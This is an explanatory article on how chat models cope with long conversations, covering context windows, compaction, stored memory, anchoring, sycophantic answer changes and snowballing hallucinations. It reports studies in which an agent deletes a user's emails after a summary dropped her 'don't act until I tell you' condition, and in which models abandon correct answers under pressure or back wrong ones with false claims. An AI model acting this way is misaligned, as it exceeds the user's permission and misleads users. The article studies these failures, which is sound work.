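| **Correction** | The new value overwrites the old one | The correction follows the old value, and the model infers which one holds |
| **Range** | Tasks that the designers prepared for | Almost any request that a user can put into words |
| **Visibility of failure** | Often an apology or a repeated question, but silent if the system skips confirmation | Usually a fluent reply that looks like a correct one |
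| **Predictability** | The same state and message normally lead to the same reply | The same transcript can lead to different replies |

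## Longer windows, summaries and stored memories since 2023

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to leave part of it out or use a model with a larger window. Since 2023 developers have worked on larger windows, on ways to choose what to leave out, and on ways to carry information from one conversation to the next.

### Dropping the oldest turns

The simplest method is to delete the earliest turns as new ones arrive. Anthropic calls this a rolling "first in, first out" system and mentions it as an option for chat interfaces. Suppose again that each turn adds 500 tokens and the window holds 4,000, roughly the limit of the first ChatGPT models. The window is full after eight turns, so the model writes its ninth reply without the first turn.

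Deleting the oldest messages first, regardless of importance, can remove essential details, because people often state their conditions at the start. In the Lisbon conversation, the woman would still see her message about stairs on her screen after the software had stopped sending it to the model, so she would have no reason to repeat it.

A condition can remain in the context after its original message is deleted if a later message repeats it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "side constraints" in *Lost in Context Compaction*. These are instructions about how to carry out a task, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". When they placed constraints in the first message of conversations of about 100,000 tokens and kept only the last five turns, almost none of the constraints remained. They also took 126 constraints from real reports of software problems worked on by agents,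 which are systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The last five turns still contained 17.5 per cent of these constraints, because some agents had restated a constraint while working.

In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) also tried dropping the oldest turns from chats of up to 12 user messages. This method did so badly that they left it out of their main comparison.

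### Larger windows

In May 2023 Anthropic raised Claude's context window from about 9,000 tokens to 100,000. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later reached two million, enough for 19 hours of audio, according to Google's *Long context*. Most leading models now offer about a million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, with input limited to 922,000.

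A million-token window would hold 2,000 turns of 500 tokens each. Documents fill it much faster. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial, Isabella He (2026) had an agent read eight long review articles totaling about 329,000 tokens.

The size of the window also depends on the product. Claude Opus 4.6 has a window of 500,000 tokens in Claude's chat app, a million in Claude Code and 200,000 in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The technology site Android Authority has criticised Google for not making clear that the window in the Gemini chat app can differ from the one it advertises for the model.

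### Whether length itself lowers accuracy

Models can overlook text inside the window. The best-known early evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three recent models with inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. One of them, Jev, got 80.4 per cent right when the evidence was near the middle.

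These results concern the position of evidence in the input. To test whether length alone matters, researchers have to add text without making the evidence harder to find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 per cent.

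Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which generally reduced the losses but did not remove them. Closed commercial models mostly did better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems and 1 point on multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths. A Claude model was the exception, losing 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. In the strictest version, on two small open models, they blocked access to the filler but kept the information and the question just as far apart. Accuracy still fell by between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the model and the task. They concluded that input length alone reduces accuracy.

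Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for retrieval, the task of finding a fact in a text. The argument starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The model gives each earlier token a score, and the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose the evidence scores 8, so that e^8 is about 2,981. A thousand irrelevant tokens that score 0 add only 1,000 to the denominator, which leaves the evidence 75 per cent of the attention. A single rival that also scores 8 would by itself cut the share to 50 per cent.

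To test this, Liu hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. With neutral filler such as random words, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right at least 96 per cent of the time. When the filler consisted of similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy at 8,000 tokens and above was 11 to 21 per cent. When Liu repeated the blocking experiment, blocking access to the neutral filler cut accuracy at 32,000 tokens to about 50 per cent, from at least 96 per cent without blocking. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps in position that blocking creates, which did not occur in the model's training.

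This seems a strong objection to the blocking experiment. The result on rival codes is harder to interpret, because once another sentence gives a different code, nothing in the text marks 4821 as the right one, and a careful human reader would also have to guess. Conversations usually contain more clues, such as "No, make it York" in the restaurant booking, which indicates the current city.

Liu's result is also consistent with length affecting reasoning. Blank space lowered the same small model's score on a multiple-choice test from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent, at only 4,096 tokens. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that irrelevant text hurt performance much more on questions requiring several steps than on simple look-ups.

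Recent large models tolerate unrelated text far better. One test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of abstract puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles, lengthening the input from about 99,000 to 791,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2 to 42.0 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 28.2 to 24.6, but neither drop was statistically significant. The shorter version already had 99,000 tokens, so the test did not measure any accuracy lost to padding before that point. Averages can also hide changes in both directions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text changed GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's answers to individual questions even though overall accuracy looked stable.

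More demanding tests still show large drops in performance on longer inputs. In *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 26 models' overall scores were on average 24.3 per cent lower for inputs of up to a million tokens than for inputs of up to 128,000. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 8.5 per cent, and was 60.5 per cent for one version of GLM-4.7. Part of the average drop reflects window limits, because the test software cut the middle out of any input that was too long for a model.

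The losses also varied by task. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 at the longer range on learning from examples in the input. In the retrieval test, a model must find one of eight similar items in a long conversation, so the other seven are closer to Liu's rival codes than to random filler. This kind of search remained hard for most models in May 2026. Anthropic still warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

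### Compaction

Compaction replaces older messages with a summary, which the same model usually writes. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that runs in the developer's own software. After each reply, the software checks the conversation's length. If the length exceeds a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, the software prompts the model to summarise the task, the work so far, any discoveries, the next steps and the user's preferences. It then replaces the whole history with the summary. In Anthropic's example, the conversation shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000 tokens.

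Claude's chat app also summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears the context limit, though Anthropic keeps the full history so that Claude can refer back to it. OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item that, according to OpenAI's *Compaction*, is not meant for people to read, so a developer cannot check whether a particular instruction was kept.

Wang and colleagues tracked what happened to one instruction when a model summarized a long conversation. They took the idea from an incident in February 2026, in which a user reported that an agent had deleted her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. In their experiment, the user asks an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent reads the emails and makes suggestions without deleting anything. When the conversation passes 100,000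 tokens, the model summarizes it. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and left out the user's condition. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails.

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. This comparison is flawed because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction, and in some sessions it might have taken that message as permission even with the full history in front of it. The contents of the summaries are better evidence. The summary had lost the condition in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37 per cent). In the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the condition, the agent deleted emails in 2 (8 per cent). When the user repeated the condition straight after the summary,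 the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so repeating it did not always stop the agent from acting on a summary that described the task wrongly.

Wang and colleagues also tested summaries on a larger scale. They inserted 15 sample constraints into long conversations, many of which they made by joining shorter ones, and used mostly small models to write the summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used stronger models in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Their agents had to recreate existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no work derived from the original. The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code.

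| Instructions | Share the summary kept |
|---|---|
| Sample constraints in long conversations (Wang and colleagues) | 17% on average |
| Constraints from real software problem reports (Wang and colleagues) | 28.6% at best |
| Three programming rules, first summary (Salle and colleagues) | about 69% |
| Three programming rules, tenth summary (Salle and colleagues) | about 36% |
| Constraints from real programming sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 81% |

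The 81 per cent figure is probably closest to what a programmer can expect today, because it comes from real sessions with a widely used product. The sample constraints were easy to leave out because they often had little to do with the surrounding conversation. Although the request for a summary mentioned constraints, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three programming rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's.

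The losses accumulate because each summary draws on the one before and nothing restores a missing rule. If every summary kept 69 per cent of the remaining rules, as the first did, fewer than 3 per cent would be left after ten. The measured figure was 36 per cent, so a rule that survives the first summary seems much more likely to survive the next.

In the real sessions, summaries lost 6 per cent of the statements about what to build but 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without knowing what it must not do. An agent can also recover the state of a half-finished program by rereading its files, but a user's prohibition may exist only in the conversation. This helps explain why Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came early or late, since the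 scores mostly measured the finished work and could stay high after a summary had dropped a rule.

Facts can disappear in the same way. In Isabella He's demonstration, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced the eight review articles. It contained all three main facts on a checklist but none of the three figures from appendix tables. This was a single run, but Anthropic itself advises against compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

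Shorter chats can lose details too. Singh and colleagues' method, published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, uses a second model to condense four turns at a time in the background. The model's instructions include examples of what to keep word for word, and a simple rule exempts dense conversations. The method cut the history by up to 72 per cent in ten-turn chats. Accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.8 per cent on maths problems that arrived piece by piece, but fell from 94.2 to 92.2 per cent on a test of recalling earlier content. Across all ten datasets, the difference in performance was not statistically significant. Summaries produced by a plain request did worse and often left out the user's instructions.

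Wang and colleagues propose storing the user's constraints in a list separate from the summary. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies each constraint into the list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list preserved more than 90 per cent of the sample constraints. On questions with two possible answers, one of which respected the constraint, the share of correct answers rose from about 54 per cent, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 per cent. The list works much like a scripted assistant's frame, except that nobody has to define the slots in advance. If the user later lifts a constraint, the software has to remove it from the list.

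### Clearing old tool results

Tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, often make up much of the text in an agent's conversation. Clearing replaces the oldest results with a short placeholder but keeps the record of each request, so the model can ask for the same file again. Anthropic's version starts clearing at 100,000 tokens by default and keeps the three most recent results. In one of Isabella He's examples, clearing two of three documents reduced the input from about 129,000 tokens to 43,000.

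Clearing leaves the user's messages intact, so it cannot remove a condition such as the one about stairs, but it can remove evidence. Suppose the Lisbon chatbot had looked up hotel prices with a tool and wrongly estimated €120 a night. Clearing would delete the price list but keep the €120 estimate, and the model could not detect the mistake without looking the prices up again. By then, they might have changed.

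Salle and colleagues combined clearing with summaries and found that it did about as well as summaries alone on reproducing published research.

### Notes in files

An agent can also write notes to files outside the conversation and open them later. When context is about to be cleared, Anthropic's software warns the model so that it can save what it needs first. The notes preserve exact figures that a summary might drop, if the model writes them down and later opens the right file.

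Salle and colleagues found that giving agents access to their full history did not improve their scores. The software saved the complete history to a file before each summary and included the file's location in the summary, so agents could look up anything the summary had left out. GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Stored notes can also get worse over time. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* attributes a collapse in puzzle accuracy to a model's repeated rewriting of its own stored lessons.

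### Stored memory across conversations

Stored memory carries information about a user into new conversations. OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2024, Google added a similar feature to Gemini later that year, and Anthropic brought memory to Claude in 2025. In ChatGPT's first version, the model saved a short note when the user asked it to remember something or when it picked out a detail as useful. Users could read and delete these notes in the settings, but deleting a conversation did not delete the notes made from it. In April 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations directly, as well as on the notes. Gemini's early version kept a list and Claude's kept a written summary of past chats, both of which users could view and edit.

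The software adds saved notes to the model's input as text, alongside the system prompt and the user's first message. The model starts with information the user did not type in this conversation and may have forgotten giving.

Suppose ChatGPT had saved "needs accommodation without stairs" from the Lisbon conversation, without recording that this applied to the friend. A year later the woman plans a solo trip to Porto, and the chatbot recommends only hotels with lifts or ground-floor rooms. She may pay more unnecessarily, and she cannot find the cause by scrolling up, because nothing in the Porto conversation mentions stairs.

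Saying "I can manage stairs" would correct the current conversation, but the old note would return in the next one unless she or the software changed it. Software that only adds notes would then supply both statements. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that once earlier facts had reversed, add-only memory did worse than no memory, while withdrawing the contradicted entries kept answers accurate.

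### Measured gains from keeping more

In tests by Salle and colleagues, some models were better at reproducing research papers when the software kept more of the conversation. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when the software compacted its context at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it did so at 260,000 or more. GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 when the summary drew on its earlier reasoning, and 0.43 when the software had deleted that reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no comparable loss in either test. The tests used only three papers and two runs of each, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

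Singh and colleagues found a similar benefit in chats full of detail. On a task of describing data from tables, the score was 0.18 when their rule left these chats uncondensed and 0.09 when it condensed them.

Context can also supply knowledge that the model never learned in training. Google presents this as a central advantage of long windows and gives an example in its technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024). Researchers put a grammar, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the model's context. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

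## Anchoring and giving way when a model is asked to revise

When a user asks a chatbot to check its answer, it may stay too close to a wrong answer or abandon a correct one. The Lisbon chatbot made the first mistake when it read a list of hotel prices near €160 and raised its estimate only from €110 to €120. If the woman had asked "Are you sure about the flights?", it might have made the second by apologising and changing a correct figure.

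Whether a round of revision helps on balance depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let p be the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × c − p × d

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one. Revision therefore raises its accuracy only if the fraction of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the fraction of right answers it changes to wrong ones.

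### Self-correction and "Are you sure?" in 2023

Several papers had reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this without giving the model any new information. They asked a question, told the model to look for problems in its answer, and then asked the question again with the review included. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent on multiple-choice common-sense questions but barely changed on school maths. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent after two rounds of review.

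Some of the earlier gains came from a flaw in the experiments. The researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model was never asked to revise an answer that was already right. This sets d to zero, which means accuracy cannot fall. Under the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent on the common-sense questions.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The wrong options in the common-sense test often looked relevant, and a request to find problems could push the model towards one of them. The wording of the request also affected how much accuracy dropped. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 74.5 per cent when it was told to find the problems if its answer was wrong, but only to 81.5 per cent when the request added that the answer might be either correct or incorrect.

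In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven kinds of classification task and challenged every answer with one of five phrases expressing doubt. On average, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 points. It fell by 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

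All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes were not random, but every model still lost accuracy. GPT-4 changed 30.3 per cent of its wrong answers and 10.4 per cent of its right ones. Since it started at about 88 per cent accuracy, the formula gives a gain of at most 3.5 points from changing wrong answers and a loss of about 9 from changing right ones. The measured net loss was 6.4 points.

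### A first answer shown or hidden

These experiments always left the first answer in view, so they could not show the effect of seeing it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated that effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In a second prompt, they repeated the question and either included the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Psychologists cannot hide a person's first answer in this way because people remember what they said.

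The second prompt also included advice from another model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out. The experimenters invented the adviser and wrote the advice to fit each condition. Two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracies made 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each.

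Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. With opposing advice, it changed its answer in 85.0 per cent of cases when the first answer was hidden and 39.2 per cent when it was visible. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised the probability it gave to that option by about 21 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

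The researchers tested three explanations for Gemma's bias toward keeping an answer it could see. The first was that Gemma might be copying the visible answer. To test this, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, against 8.8 per cent for the correct one, so its final answer still depended on the question. The second was that text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge from training. But the bias persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, where Gemma changed 33.2 per cent of hidden answers and 17.2 per cent of visible ones.

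In the third test, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma changed 31.3 per cent of hidden answers and 33.2 per cent of visible ones, which was not a significant difference.

This result is hard to defend as good reasoning. Gemma gave weight only to its own earlier answer, which adds little to what it could work out again from the question, and ignored the second opinion that another model's answer provides. The result also distinguishes the effect from anchoring in the narrow sense, which even a random number from a wheel of fortune can produce. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a pull towards self-consistency.

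However, part of the gap between 32.5 and 13.1 per cent is harmless. A model that could not see its first answer sometimes gave a different one because of random sampling. Without any advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2 per cent of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7 per cent when they were visible. Most users would welcome that stability. The rise in confidence is better evidence of a bias, because nothing about the city had changed.

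### How far advice should move an answer

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for the response to advice. Suppose a model is 75 per cent confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says a. Out of 400 such questions, b is correct in 300 and a in 100. The adviser wrongly says a in 90 of the 300 and rightly says a in 70 of the 100. So the adviser says a 160 times, and b is correct in 90 of them:

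P(b | adviser says a) = (0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 / 0.4 ≈ 0.56

The model's confidence in b should fall by 19 percentage points, but it should still answer b. With two options, it should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. If the adviser had said b, the model's confidence should have risen to 87.5 per cent.

Gemma's confidence changed about 1.1 times as much as the benchmark called for when advice agreed with its hidden answer, and 2.58 times as much when advice opposed it. If the average for opposing advice held in the example, confidence in b would fall by 48 points, to about 27 per cent, and the model would switch to a. The next table gives the confidence at which Gemma was equally likely to keep or change a hidden answer after opposing advice.

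| Adviser's stated accuracy | Where an ideal reasoner would switch | Where Gemma 3 12B switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence. Gemma still tended to switch to such an adviser's answer unless its confidence in its own answer was above 77 per cent.

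The calculation assumes that the adviser and the model make mistakes independently. According to the prompt, both learned from the same data, which makes shared mistakes more likely. But shared mistakes would leave slightly more than 56 per cent for b, so allowing for them makes Gemma's reaction look worse.

Larger models also gave opposing advice too much weight. They differed more in how far a visible first answer protected them.

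| Model | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer visible | Size of the reaction relative to the ideal, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

In an ordinary chat the first answer is visible, so the two biases act in opposite directions. For Gemma 3 27B they almost cancelled out, and its average confidence after opposing advice was within a point of the ideal. GPT-4o's was 25 points too low. Even when the average error is near zero, errors on individual questions can be large, and the two biases could easily stop cancelling out if the wording changes.

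Training models to please human raters may have made them too deferential. Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy is the whole explanation, because a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement, and Gemma hardly did. (Sycophancy over long chats is a separate problem, covered later.)

### Numbers supplied by the user

A user can also set the anchor, for example by asking whether a hotel costs more or less than €80 before asking what it costs. To measure the effect, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) asks each question with a high number, 1.5 times the true value, and again with a low one, the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is

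[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. An index of 0 means that the number had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved in full proportion to it. If the true price is €120, the two anchors are €180 and €80. A model that answers €130 after the first and €110 after the second has an index of about 0.21.

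The experiment presents the same numbers in two ways, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as figures from a reliable source. Only being influenced by the random numbers is plainly an error, so a good reasoner would have an index near 0 for them and a higher one for the reliable source. A user's own figure is usually somewhere between the two in reliability, since someone who mentions €80 may have seen that price or may be guessing.

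Earlier studies had established the effect in models. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, looked directly at the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers. In most of them, the probabilities shifted towards the anchor, by amounts that varied widely. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found the effect milder in models that reason before answering. Of the remedies tested, reasoning helped most, but none removed the effect.

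Accuracy alone does not protect a model from anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which accurate models with low confidence gave in to anchors, while models that were confidently wrong resisted them. Kumaran and colleagues found that models' susceptibility to advice depended on confidence in the same way.

### Results from 2026

Newer models give way less often, but the improvement is uneven. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models. On very hard exam questions, mistaken criticism made the weakest model, 3.5 Flash-Lite, abandon 70.2 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 7.5 per cent for 4.0 Argon. When judging whether code met a list of requirements, even Argon reversed about one in ten correct judgements after a complaint that named no fault.

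*Certainty robustness* (2026) repeated the "Are you sure?" challenge on 200 maths and reasoning questions. Gemini 3 Pro held up best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate after the challenge as before, and GPT-5.2 was severely unstable. Llama 4 Scout, the least accurate model, improved from 73 right answers to 79. It corrected 12 of its 127 wrong answers (9 per cent) and changed 6 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones (8 per cent). It showed little ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and its score rose because it had more wrong answers to change.

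The same arithmetic explains much of an apparent exception to the 2023 results. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a cue to reconsider raised accuracy on maths problems from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. These were about 23 per cent of its wrong answers and about 23 per cent of its right ones, so accuracy rose because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones. At those rates, a model that started above roughly 50 per cent would have lost accuracy. On crosswords, the same cue added less than half a percentage point.

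A plausible argument for a wrong answer can also make a model abandon a correct one, even when no user has expressed disapproval. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options on a multiple-choice test, then showed each model one of these arguments after it had answered correctly. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5 per cent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4 per cent and the small, older Llama-3.1-8B 97.3 per cent. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the average share of correct answers abandoned by 7.1 percentage points.

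In Kumaran's experiment, seeing its own earlier answer made a model less likely to change it, whereas here an argument attributed to the model made it more likely to give way. In both cases the model gave extra weight to text labelled as its own. This tendency may be weaker in newer models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented models with moral dilemmas and a position attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. Older models stuck to the position far more when the prompt labelled it as their own past judgement, but the effect was much smaller in newer ones.

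Some apparent deference occurs without another speaker. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer inserted into the context swayed models 91.6 per cent of the time when it was attributed to no one, compared with 51.3 per cent when it was attributed to one named speaker. A wrong answer that a user pastes in for checking could therefore mislead the model even if the user expresses no opinion about it.

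Other evidence suggests that models hold on to earlier conclusions too firmly. *DERELAB* (2026) tests models on conclusions that new facts can overturn, as when someone concludes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin. Models handled facts that supported their earlier conclusion better than facts that defeated it. The task differs from those in which models overreacted to opposing advice, which may explain the apparent contradiction. An adviser who says "a" supplies the new answer, whereas a model that reads "penguin" has to work out that its conclusion no longer holds. The Lisbon price list is closer to this second case. Models show a similar inertia when users add requirements one at a time, which a later section covers.

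The effect of reasoning modes is less clear. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched them off, so their figures may overstate how often models abandon correct answers when reasoning is on. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed the same bias towards its visible answer as Gemma. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a failure that only reasoning models can have. Under repeated pressure, the model's written reasoning stays correct while its final answer changes to a wrong one. The strong evidence for this comes from one family of open models, Qwen3. Two others gave way so rarely that there were only 9 to 21 cases to examine.

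Many of these flip rates also lack a baseline. A model that is about equally likely to give either of two answers will often change its answer when asked twice, whatever the user says. GPT-4o did so even when it received no advice. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) accounts for this by comparing challenged conversations with a control in eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### When keeping an answer is reasonable

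"Are you sure?" can be evidence, if people ask it more often after wrong answers. Suppose a user asks it after 60 per cent of wrong answers and 30 per cent of right ones. A model that was 75 per cent confident should then drop to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 60 per cent

A model whose answer is questioned should check it again, but on a question with two possible answers it should keep its answer unless the check finds a reason to change it. In the FlipFlop experiment, the follow-up question came after every answer, so it gave no information about whether the answer was right, though the models could not have known this.

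Instructing a model to stand firm can also make it reject valid corrections. Bui gave models equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints about exam answers. Stronger instructions to stand firm led the models to reject more of both. Training a model to stand firm can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues for separately measuring how often a model abandons a right answer under pressure without evidence and how often it corrects a wrong one when given evidence.

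Bui instead has the model write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each claim before it reads the user's reply. If a claim is well supported and the complaint is vague, the model keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the model investigates. In the code reviews, this method cut reversals of correct judgements from 12.2 per cent to 0.02 per cent across the five models.

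Most of the effect came from the timing of the record. In a smaller test, the models received mistaken complaints about 75 sound reports and calculations, and valid corrections to 25 flawed ones.

| Method | Sound work spoiled | Flawed work fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

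The complaint evidently influences any assessment the model writes after reading it. Models reviewing code without an earlier record lost about as much confidence in correct judgements as in incorrect ones. The test used simulated users whose mistaken complaints were mostly brief and vague. Real users often mix a valid point with a mistaken one, which would be harder to handle.

An early record can also preserve a mistake. On financial calculations, the smaller Gemini models often started with a wrong figure, and keeping it after a helpful hint lowered their accuracy. In unfinished programming work, writing a record at every turn could make the model keep a poor draft. Bui got better results by having the model write a record only when its confidence was below 90 per cent. With mixed feedback, this raised the share of real bugs that Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed from 52 to 74 per cent.

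### What outside checks add

A test or a retrieved source gives the model information it did not have when it first answered. Huang and colleagues recommended such feedback in 2023, citing work in which models repaired programs after running them and corrected factual claims with search engines. In the opening formula, a good check raises c without raising d, because a passing test indicates that a right answer should be left alone.

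Bui found that asking models for evidence helped when they could point to a test run or a specific passage. On exam questions with no tools available, the models often wrote filler such as "checked manually", and accuracy fell slightly.

When there is no outside check, generating several new answers can work better than having the model discuss its first one. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote among nine separate GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2 per cent on school maths, while a debate between copies of the model using the same number of answers scored 83.0 per cent. However, a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

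For the Lisbon trip, a calculator would catch the wrong total and the hotel's page would show the correct price. Neither would reveal that the guesthouse has no lift unless the model also looked for that. A program that passes all its tests can still fail in a case nobody tested, so a specific complaint deserves a new check. The model also has to distinguish the results of its checks from what people have merely said. Bui reports that in long coding sessions, a model sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later record as if it were a verified fact.

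## How errors accumulate over many steps and repeated edits

In the Lisbon conversation, the chatbot correctly added a day trip to a total that was already €100 too low, so the new total was wrong too. An early mistake can make later work wrong even if the model makes no others. It can also make new mistakes more likely, and detecting the two effects requires different experiments.

### Snowballing answers in 2023

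A language model that gives a wrong answer may then support it with further false claims, which it can often identify as false when asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this pattern hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) In 2023, for example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number because 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

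Zhang and colleagues put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 500 each on whether a number was prime, whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a particular college, and whether a list of 12 one-way flights connected two cities. GPT-3.5 answered 39.9 per cent correctly and GPT-4 16.6 per cent. Every wrong answer came with a justification. The researchers took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-3.5 identified 67 per cent of its claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The version of the study published in 2024 added Llama 2 70B, which identified 94 per cent.

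Their explanation is that the models answered before working through the problem. Both models began more than 95 per cent of their replies with "Yes" or "No". Deciding whether a number is prime takes a series of calculations, but a model that answers immediately has to decide while producing a single token. If that token is wrong, it stays in the text, and any explanation that fits "No, 9677 is not prime" has to contain a false factor.

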